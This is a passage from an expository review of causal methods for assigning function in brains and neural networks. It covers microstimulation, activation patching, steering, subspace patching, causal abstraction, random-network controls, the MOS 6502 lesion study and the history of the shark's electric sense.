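At one site, the current changed the monkey's choices as much as an extra 7.7% of the dots would have, and at another, as much as an extra 20.1%. These effects are large, since the threshold in the team's recording example was 6.1%. The current had a significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites tested, and at 29 of those the monkey chose the preferred direction more often.

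The current probably did not bias the monkeys' answers by pushing their eyes towards one of the answer targets, because the targets' positions varied from site to site and had no consistent link to the direction of motion. The effect also shrank or disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. In one case, two sites 0.25 mm apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's answers in opposite directions.

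If MT had only a permissive role, increasing its activity should not favour the direction the stimulated neurons prefer, so the stimulation results are strong evidence for an instructive role. They don't show that monkeys use MT for all motion perception, because Newsome and colleagues chose a display that suits MT neurons and adjusted it to the neurons at each site.

The stimulation results would be harder to interpret without the lesions and recordings. Stimulating LIP also influences monkeys' decisions about moving dots and how long they take to decide, yet Katz and colleagues found that silencing LIP had no clear effect on sensitivity. Stimulation alone cannot show whether LIP makes a contribution that other areas can replace or the current affects the decision by a route the monkey doesn't normally rely on.

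Using more current doesn't help. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* reports that stimulation in MT and a neighbouring area often makes monkeys less accurate as well as biasing them. At about 80 microamps or more, this general disruption tends to outweigh the specific bias.

Human patients can describe what they experience during stimulation. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews such reports, mostly from people with epilepsy or blindness. Stimulating primary visual cortex reliably produces small spots of light. One patient with an electrode over a colour-sensitive area saw a "blue, purple colour", and recordings from the same electrode showed the strongest response to blue-purple.

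Results from face-selective areas are less consistent. In one study, stimulation at two-thirds of the sites made patients hallucinate faces or temporarily disrupted their ability to name familiar ones. In another, it produced either nothing or a spot of light. Cicmil and Krug suggest that higher visual areas may work with patterns of activity too complex for a single electrode to reproduce. If so, failing to evoke a face is weak evidence that an area has no role in seeing faces.

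### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because the researcher inserts a value that the component actually produces on some input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates the procedure with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one.
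3. Let the rest of the network continue, and see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If the answer changes, the component carries information that the model can use to choose between the two cities. The prompts should differ only in the detail under study, because the patch also copies any other differences.

To measure partial effects, let *m* be the model's preference for the first prompt's answer, for instance the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Researchers often call the first run clean and the second corrupted. They can copy the component's activation in either direction:

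restoring effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

corrupting effect = (m_clean − m_patched) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

To measure the restoring effect, the researcher copies the component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. A value of 1 means this activation is enough to bring back the original answer, given everything else in the corrupted run. To measure the corrupting effect, the researcher copies the activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is the same as counterfactual ablation. A value of 1 then means the patch removes the whole preference that separated the two runs. In both cases, 0 means the patch made no difference.

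The two effects can differ greatly, as in the three-unit network. Let the stripe run be the clean run, the blank run be the corrupted run, and *m* be the output *y*.

| Intervention | Picture | y before | y after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A from the stripe run | Blank | 0 | 1 |
| Copy A from the blank run | Stripe | 1 | 1 |
| Copy A and C from the blank run | Stripe | 1 | 0 |
| Copy B from the stripe run | Blank | 0 | 0 |
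| Copy C from the stripe run | Blank | 0 | 0 |
| Force C to 1 | Blank | 0 | 1 |

A has a restoring effect of 1 but a corrupting effect of 0, because C compensates only when there is a stripe. An experimenter who measured only the corrupting effect would conclude that A does nothing. Measuring both effects would give them a reason to look for a backup. Patching also distinguishes A from B, which recording and probing could not do.

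Copying C has no effect in either direction because C is 0 in both runs. Forcing C to 1 makes the output indicate a stripe, but C never equals 1 while A is working. The experiment shows that C can drive the output, but it would be a mistake to conclude that C normally signals the stripe.

### Steering

Steering a model is like forcing C to 1. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model runs:

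h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe, as in the later Othello experiments, or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Another common choice is the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) mentions a well-known case in which researchers used an SAE feature to steer a model towards responses about the Golden Gate Bridge.

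A result like this shows that later layers can turn the added signal into text about the bridge. The model may still use a different direction when it writes about the bridge without steering, and a large α may create activations that no text would produce. The evidence would be stronger if the direction were active at a similar strength whenever the unsteered model brings up the bridge, and if removing it made the model less likely to do so.

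### Input features and output features

Researchers often choose SAE features for steering by reading descriptions of the texts that activate them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* notes that in AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods, SAEs did worse than fine-tuning, difference in means and even prompting the model.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* attributes most of that gap to the choice of features. A feature's influence on the output predicted how well it would steer the model, but the inputs that activated it predicted this poorly. Choosing features by their influence closed most of the gap. So a feature that responds to a concept may be poor at making the model produce that concept.

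The same distinction affects how researchers label features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests how well each description fits the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the output. Combining descriptions based on top-activating examples with two kinds based on the output gave the best results on both tests. Sometimes the combination suggested a meaning that no single description gave. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge feature" doesn't show whether researchers tested what activates the feature or how it affects the output.

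*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. An SAE can split one concept among several similar features, and selecting by correlation may miss some of them. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well.

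In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict the steering strength a feature needs from how closely other features' directions crowd around its own. The rank correlation was at most 0.546 in absolute value, and it weakened in deep layers, where the strength needed exceeded the team's limit. If the arrangement of directions affects how easily a feature steers the model, a failed steering attempt is only weak evidence that the feature has no causal role.

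### Patching along one direction

Researchers can also patch one direction instead of a whole component. If *h* is the component's current activation, *s* is the stored one and *v* has length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h + (s·v − h·v)v

Subspace patching replaces only the component of an activation *h* along a direction *v*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that this can create a signal path the model doesn't normally use, even though it seems more precise than replacing all of *h*.

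In the three-unit network, B varies with the stripe but has no connection to the output, while C is connected to the output but never varies. Let *v* be the direction halfway between them, with a component of 1/√2 in each. The activation along *v* is 1/√2 in the stripe run and 0 in the blank run. Patching along *v* from the stripe run into the blank run therefore adds 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 0.5 to both B and C, and the output rises from 0 to 0.5.

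Patching B alone, C alone, or both units in full would change nothing. The patch along *v* works only because it uses the difference in B to switch on C. An experimenter who saw only the result might conclude that the network represents stripes along this direction.

The study found such a direction in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Its method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answers in the intended way. The researchers applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which comes after the heads that signal the repeated name's position and before the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

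The researchers patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. A loss of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and a larger loss means it tends to prefer the wrong name. They also repeated each patch with only the part of the direction that can affect later computation. For the MLP, they removed the part that its output weights cancel, and for the residual stream, they removed the part that doesn't affect where the name movers attend.

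| What they patched | Preference removed (%) | Wrong name predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the single direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. In the residual stream, all three patches gave consistent results, so patching along a direction does not always mislead. Most worryingly, when the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers as a control, they could still find a direction with an even stronger effect, which cannot have come from training.

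### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information across units. They also argue that the results for the MLP are too weak to count as finding anything. The patch made the model choose the wrong name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. In their own work on another model, similar patches produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time.

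The original study had already addressed this objection. Several components together signal the name's position, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't show what the direction represents.

Wu and colleagues also object to the test that keeps only the readable part of a direction. The original study illustrates its argument with a network whose three hidden units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*:

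y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Here h₃ carries the signal, h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. But keeping only the readable part of the h₃ direction leaves just 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would reject the direction that both sides consider genuine.

The 20% figure depends on the readable part being shorter than the full direction, and rescaling that part to length 1 restores the whole effect. But rescaling also restores the whole effect for the misleading direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, so the test cannot single out that direction in this network with or without rescaling. The original study acknowledges that the distinction is artificial in such a small example.

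The objection to the test has some force, but the evidence from GPT-2 small doesn't rest on that test alone. Patching the whole MLP failed to move the model towards the wrong name, and the search for a direction succeeded even with random weights. The MLP might contain two signals about the name's position that normally cancel out, which would also explain these results. The original study calls this unlikely, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating components. In any case, signals that cancel out would give the MLP little role in the model's normal answer.

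### Locating facts and editing them

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to test the intuitive assumption that the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it.

To locate facts, they used causal tracing, a form of patching in the restoring direction. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy MLP outputs from the clean run into the noisy one, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability returns. If it rose to 0.462, the restoring effect would be

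(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

They edited facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Across 652 facts, the tracing effect at layer 6 correlated at −0.13 with the success of an edit at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

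One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The team also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

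Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a run of the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override that information. They doubt that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored, but they don't think their results invalidate tracing.

Dormant directions may explain why some edits work in the wrong place. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* closely approximated many ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by changing activations along one direction in an MLP. When the researchers kept only the readable part of each direction, every edit scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. This suggests that an edit can work by opening a dormant path through an MLP, whether or not that MLP normally helps to recall the fact.

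### Causal abstraction

A patching result is easier to interpret if the researcher predicts it in advance. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a general way to do this as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour and pairs each variable in the algorithm with part of the network. Changing a variable should then affect the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the paired part affects the network's output.

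The usual test takes two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but sets one variable to its value on the source. In the network, the researcher patches the component paired with that variable from the source run into the base run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of tests in which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

One possible algorithm for the three-unit network has a single variable, *S*, which is 1 for a stripe and 0 for a blank. The algorithm outputs *S*. There are four possible pairs of base and source.

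| Part of the network paired with S | Tests in which the outputs agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| B | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| A and C together | 4 of 4 | 100% |

B does nothing but still scores 50%, because the outputs always agree when the base and the source are the same picture. A fails only when the base has a stripe and the source is blank, because the algorithm then outputs 0 while C keeps the network's output at 1. Pairing *S* with A and C together gives a perfect score, but this result alone would not show that A normally carries the signal without C.

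In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers use DAS to transform the activations before deciding which part to pair with each variable. The transformation is normally linear, specifically a rotation of the activation space. The definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated ones, as long as they are reversible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further limits, this freedom makes causal abstraction uninformative, because under fairly weak assumptions researchers can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that the network's hidden layers keep different inputs distinct. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently flexible transformation can then identify the input from the activations and carry out the algorithm's computation itself, which is also a concern with powerful probes.

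Sutter and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They took language models with random weights, which cannot do the task with Mary and John, and tried to match them to an algorithm that can. With flexible transformations, the match was 100% accurate. An earlier study had found that a network's first layer was easier to match to the algorithms than later layers. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used more flexible transformations, and that difference disappeared.

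Allowing only linear transformations avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks encode their variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear search may miss real structure, while an unrestricted one can find structure anywhere.

The proof does not undermine the many studies that use linear transformations, but the misleading direction in GPT-2 small shows that they need controls too. One control is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and compare its accuracy with the trained network's. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler transformations became enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the transformation needed may therefore be better evidence of what a network has learned than the accuracy achieved.

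## Tests on systems whose workings are known

The three-unit network is a small example of a general test. A researcher takes a system with a known mechanism, applies a method as if the mechanism were hidden, and compares the result with what is known. The system can be a machine that engineers designed, a network that researchers built to run a chosen algorithm, or a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for the method to find. A method that fails such a test deserves less trust when it is applied to a brain or a language model.

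### Experiments on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections of 3,510 transistors. Their simulation gives the state of every transistor at every moment and is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each, without a player because the simulation was too slow.

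Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts, such as the registers that hold small numbers and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience methods would lead towards a description like this.

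Each lesion forced one transistor to stay on, and the researchers checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

If a lesion stops only Donkey Kong, the transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong and not for the other two games. This doesn't show that the transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong, even if another lesion stops only Space Invaders and the two transistors form a double dissociation. The chip is older than all three games, so its designers can't have included a transistor for Donkey Kong. Each transistor plays a small part in some general operation, such as adding two binary digits. Presumably Donkey Kong uses that operation before its first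 frame and the other two games don't. The lesion would also stop any other program that needed the operation.

Another problem is that a transistor stuck in the "on" position sends a constant signal that is often false, much like a badly chosen replacement value in an ablation. This false signal may be why some of the 1,560 lesions stopped every game.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same calculation at every step. Whole games differ from one another in too many ways. Newsome and Paré's monkeys judged either moving dots or stationary stripes, a much narrower comparison.

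The other analyses produced results that looked a lot like results from brains.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Tuning curves, which compare a transistor's switching rate with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors had strong tuning | None of the five examples shown relates directly to brightness |
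| Average activity in each region | Different rhythms in different regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity | The registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | Each affects the other |
| Summarising the activity of all transistors with six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

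The tuning curves show most clearly how recording can mislead. Jonas and Kording think the curves probably reflect differences between stages of the game, which happen to coincide with differences in brightness. The Granger analysis found some real influences, including the one from the registers to the accumulator, but a researcher without the engineers' diagram could not have distinguished them from the false ones.

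Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains than on the chip. They agree that the differences between the two call for caution, since brains are slower and far more parallel, a typical neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, and evolution works differently from a small team of engineers. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no limits on experiments. Brains also share some features with the chip, such as modules that switch their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that may act as clocks.

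This reply is good for recording, because neurons can be tuned to things they play no part in, as those in LIP may be. It is weaker for lesions. Nearly half of the single-transistor lesions stopped every game because the chip has few spare parts, while a brain can lose many neurons with little effect. Jonas and Kording describe their study as a test of the "naïve use" of each method. They did not vary the input systematically or use one method to check another, so the study doesn't show that a well-designed combination of methods would fail.

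### Networks built to run a known algorithm

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a program that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, so whoever wrote the code knows what the transformer computes and how. But the weights are not very realistic, and according to the paper, nobody is likely to ever build a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers trained under constraints that make each one implement a known circuit generated by Tracr. The researchers used these models to compare methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, did substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. ACDC showed no statistically significant difference from a version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each connection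 instead of measuring it directly.

Each of these models has only one algorithmic circuit, whereas a language model does many things at once. Finding that circuit therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a language model, but a method that misses it is unlikely to do better on a larger model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four tasks in ordinary language models. The table shows how often each model answers correctly.

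| Task | Llama-3.1 8B (%) | Gemma-2 2B (%) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (%) | GPT-2 small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about Mary and John | 71 | 83 | 99 | 92 |
| Multiple choice about an object's colour | 92 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Arithmetic: addition | 96 | 65 | 37 | 0 |
| Arithmetic: subtraction | 88 | 43 | 29 | 10 |
| School science: easier questions | 93 | 79 | 73 | 3 |
| School science: harder questions | 79 | 59 | 58 | 3 |

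These figures limit what the benchmark can test, because there is little point in looking for the circuit behind an ability the model lacks.

The first part of the benchmark compares methods of finding circuits. It uses the same faithfulness score as Hanna and colleagues, on which the whole model scores 1. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that lower the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that write against the correct name. That is good if the aim is to find what helps the model, but bad if the aim is to explain everything it does. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures:

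CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit a method finds when it can keep a share *k* of the model's connections. If *f* were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2, which looks better than the whole model. CMD would be 0.2, which shows a mismatch with the model because a perfect match scores 0. In practice, the team estimates both measures from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. Using several sizes also prevents a method from looking good because its developers picked a favourable one.

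The best methods for finding circuits were attribution, which estimates how much each connection matters, and mask optimisation, which learns which connections to keep.

The second part tests how well methods can locate a variable from a known algorithm in the model's activations. DAS did best, and SAE features were no better than single units. The comparison favours DAS, because it searches for a variable the researcher has specified, whereas an SAE learns its features without being given that variable. The result still matters to a researcher who already knows which variable to look for.

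Researchers later submitted new methods to a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Nonlinear methods substantially improved results for locating variables. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough transformation can match an algorithm to a network with random weights, so a higher score from a nonlinear method doesn't necessarily mean it is better at finding what the model computes.

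Only one of the benchmark's five models has a known circuit. The team trained this small network to handle the sentences about Mary and John in a specified way, so they can check which connections a method gets right. For the other four, the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. More than one circuit can do this, so the measure is not enough to identify the right one.

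### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation that passes the usual tests, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, so it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network could do this with different algorithms, such as checking for "either input but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

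The team first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 had perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates, consistent with the units' activations, and found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that could correspond to each algorithm's variables. They found 159 such mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

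The problem was worse in larger networks. When the team increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

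Méloux and colleagues trained a large network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they searched its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Some of these numbers are large because the circuit test is lenient. In the three-unit network, every set of units that contains A or C reproduces the output when the other units are set to zero, so six of the eight possible sets pass. The set of A and B would count as a separate circuit from A alone, even though B is idle. Keeping only the smallest circuits still leaves two, A alone and C alone.

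*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how further interventions can rule out incomplete explanations. Its example is a network in which two units copy the input and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit can do the task alone, and because they are interchangeable, choosing the simplest explanation doesn't decide between them. If a researcher forces the first unit to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but an explanation containing only the second unit predicts 0. Only the explanation containing both units correctly predicts the result of every such intervention.

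The same approach works on the three-unit network. Forcing A to 1 when the input is a blank changes the output to 1, so C alone cannot predict the output. A alone is also insufficient, because the output stays at 1 when A is set to 0 for a stripe input. A and C together are the smallest set that correctly predicts the result of every intervention.

However, all 159 matches in the XOR network passed a test based on interventions, so interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations to one. In a large network, researchers also don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

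Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that these tests can't always decide between explanations, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be happy with any explanation that works. It matters more for a claim about what a component does. Even then, the results show only a limit of the tests. Dennett goes further and argues that function has no single right answer. In the three-unit network, however, the wiring determines which unit normally carries the signal, so that question does have a right answer.

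### Controls on untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found small regions of the fish whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in 20 gives a positive result when there is nothing to find.

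Untrained networks serve as a control in interpretability, as the dead salmon did in fMRI. Heap and colleagues often found that descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to roughly chance. A random network that always receives the same vector for the same token still passes on information about which token it received, and an SAE can find features in that information.

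Heap and colleagues could, however, distinguish the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random models, it stayed lower and did not increase in this way. The team claims only that high average scores don't show that SAEs find something extra in trained models, and does not rule out that they do.

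*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to *B* copies of the network with different random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies are just enough to reach the usual 5% threshold. The paper used 100 copies in each of three tests of linear probes.

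| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer was significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | The final layers were clearly better |

In the film review test, probes on every layer of BERT easily beat random guessing. But words such as "excellent" are a good clue to whether a review is positive, and a probe can learn to recognise them even after they pass through random layers. Guessing is therefore a poor baseline for a claim about what BERT has learned, though the test doesn't show that BERT lacks information about whether a review is positive.

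The choice of which parts of the network to randomise also matters. For the place names, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with for each token. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones by the end of the model, but much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training helped at all, rather than whether the layers added anything.

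Researchers can also shuffle the labels, use a partly trained model or randomly rotate the activation space. A rotation preserves everything a linear probe could find but mixes the units together, so it is a good control for the claim that single units have a special role.

### Failures of a method and badly posed questions

The microprocessor's accumulator affects its registers, but Granger causality analysis missed this for the game Pitfall. Whether one affects the other is a good question, and the fault was in the method, so a better method might answer it correctly.

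Transistors are not for particular games, so it is a bad question to ask which game a transistor is for. More data would not have helped, since the simulation already showed exactly what happened after each lesion. A better question would be which operation the transistor contributes to.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction and divides the problems into four kinds. Most of the failures in the previous sections fit one of these kinds.

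| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is unreliable | The salmon, or a feature whose description score changes with each sample | Statistical corrections and repeated measurements |
| No explanation of the chosen kind fits well | Linear probes for black and white discs in the Othello model | A different kind of explanation, such as "mine" and "yours" |
| Several explanations fit equally well | The 85 circuits for XOR | More interventions, or stricter limits on what counts as an explanation |
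| The measurement doesn't match the claim | Treating information that a probe can read as evidence that the network computed it | Random networks as controls, and tests of whether the network uses the information |

Better statistics solve only the first problem, and the fourth still appears in new kinds of model. Some recent models reason in internal activations instead of written words, and researchers have proposed explanations of how these hidden "thoughts" lead to the models' answers. But the paper cites studies, including two from 2026, which found that the thoughts often don't cause the answers. A pattern in those activations can therefore be real without explaining what the model does.

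Non-unique circuits can also result from a vague question. In the three-unit network, A and C are both correct answers to "Which circuit does the task?" if the question means which units could produce the right output by themselves. Only A is correct if it means which unit carries the signal when the network is intact.

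## How neuroethologists assigned two sensory functions

Neuroethologists study how nervous systems produce natural behaviour. They have no design diagram of an animal to check their answers against, so they combine recordings and lesions with anatomy, behavioural experiments, fieldwork and comparisons between species. In this way they explained how sharks find fish buried in sand and largely explained how toads recognise prey.

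### The ampullae of Lorenzini before 1960

In 1678, the Italian anatomist Stefano Lorenzini described the pores that dot the front of a shark's head. Each pore opened into a transparent, jelly-filled tube, sometimes several inches long (Fields, 2007). Lorenzini considered whether the tubes produced the slime that covers fish, but decided that they didn't and suspected some "more hidden function".

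With better microscopes, 19th-century anatomists found that each tube ends in a small pouch, or ampulla, and that a nerve runs from there towards the brain. The ampullae had to be sense organs, but the anatomy didn't show what they sensed. *Electroreception in marine fishes* (Newton, Gill and Kajiura, 2019) lists the main proposals that followed.

| Proposed stimulus | An early proponent | Evidence |
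|---|---|---|
| Touch or water movement | Parker, 1909 | A dogfish reacted when he gently touched the tubes, after he had removed the surrounding skin |
| Temperature | Sand, late 1930s | Cooling made the nerve fire faster, and a change of 0.2 °C was enough |
| Salinity | Loewenstein and Ishiko, 1962 | The organ responded to changes in the salt around it |

All three proposals rested on real responses, but a response to a stimulus doesn't show that the organ evolved to detect it. Fields points out that people also react when something pokes them in the eye.

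Around 1960, the British biologist R. W. Murray repeated Sand's recordings with more modern instruments. He confirmed the responses to temperature, pressure and touch, and found that the ampullae also responded to slight differences in salinity. Then he switched on an electric field near the opening of a tube. The firing rate rose when the negative pole was near the opening and fell when the positive pole was.

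The strength of an electric field in water is the change in voltage per unit of distance. In Murray's most sensitive nerve fibres, switching a field of 1 to 2 microvolts per centimetre on or off changed the firing rate by 10%. Spreading the 1.5 volts of an AA battery evenly over 15 kilometres would give a field of 1 microvolt per centimetre.

Murray's result added a candidate without ruling out the others. Comparing sensitivities can't identify the organ's function, because there is no way to say whether 0.2 °C is a smaller change than 1 microvolt per centimetre. A fairer comparison would need to include how much temperature, pressure, salinity and electric fields vary where sharks live, which nerve recordings don't measure.

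The Dutch biologist Adrianus Kalmijn made a similar complaint in *Bioelectric Fields in Sea Water and the Function of the Ampullae*, writing that the recordings had left the old question of the organ's function unanswered. Sand and Murray had worked with freshly killed animals whose ampullae they had partly or completely separated from the body, and Kalmijn considered their test stimuli rather unnatural.

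### From a rusty wire to the ampullae

American Scientist's *The Discovery of the Shark's Electric Sense* (2022) traces the first evidence from living sharks to 1935, when the physiologist Sven Dijkgraaf noticed by accident that a captive shark recoiled from a rusty wire without touching it. Blindfolded sharks also recoiled when the wire was several centimetres away, but they ignored a glass rod until it touched them.

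Parker, who had proposed touch as the function of the ampullae, had seen a similar reaction in catfish in 1917. He and a colleague traced it to the weak electric currents that metal generates in water. Dijkgraaf suspected that his sharks were also reacting to such currents, and about 25 years later Kalmijn, working with him in Utrecht, confirmed it.

Kalmijn then measured how weak a field the animals could detect. Resting sharks contracted their eyelids in a field of 0.1 microvolts per centimetre. In rays, close relatives of sharks that also have ampullae, the heartbeat slowed briefly at 0.01 microvolts per centimetre. This is a hundredth of the weakest field Murray reported for single nerve fibres, presumably because the brain can combine signals from many ampullae.

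By then, researchers knew that the ampullae responded to electric fields and that sharks did too, but the sharks might have been detecting the fields with their lateral line, a row of organs that sense water movement. Dijkgraaf and Kalmijn tested this in 1963 by cutting nerve fibres from the ampullae. The operation was difficult because these fibres run mixed with those of the lateral line almost to their ends, so they first had to study the anatomy to tell the fibres apart. Cutting the ampullary nerves abolished the reactions to electric fields, and Dijkgraaf and Kalmijn concluded that the ampullae alone were responsible for them.

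The structure of the tubes also suits this role. Their walls resist electric current, while the jelly inside conducts about as well as seawater. A tube therefore works rather like an insulated wire that connects the water at the pore to the sensory cells in the ampulla. If a tube of length *L* lies along an even field of strength *E*, the voltage difference between its ends is

V = E × L

A field of 1 microvolt per centimetre gives a voltage difference of 1 microvolt along a 1-centimetre tube and 10 microvolts along a 10-centimetre one. This would explain why sharks have such long tubes, which a touch or temperature sensor would not obviously need.

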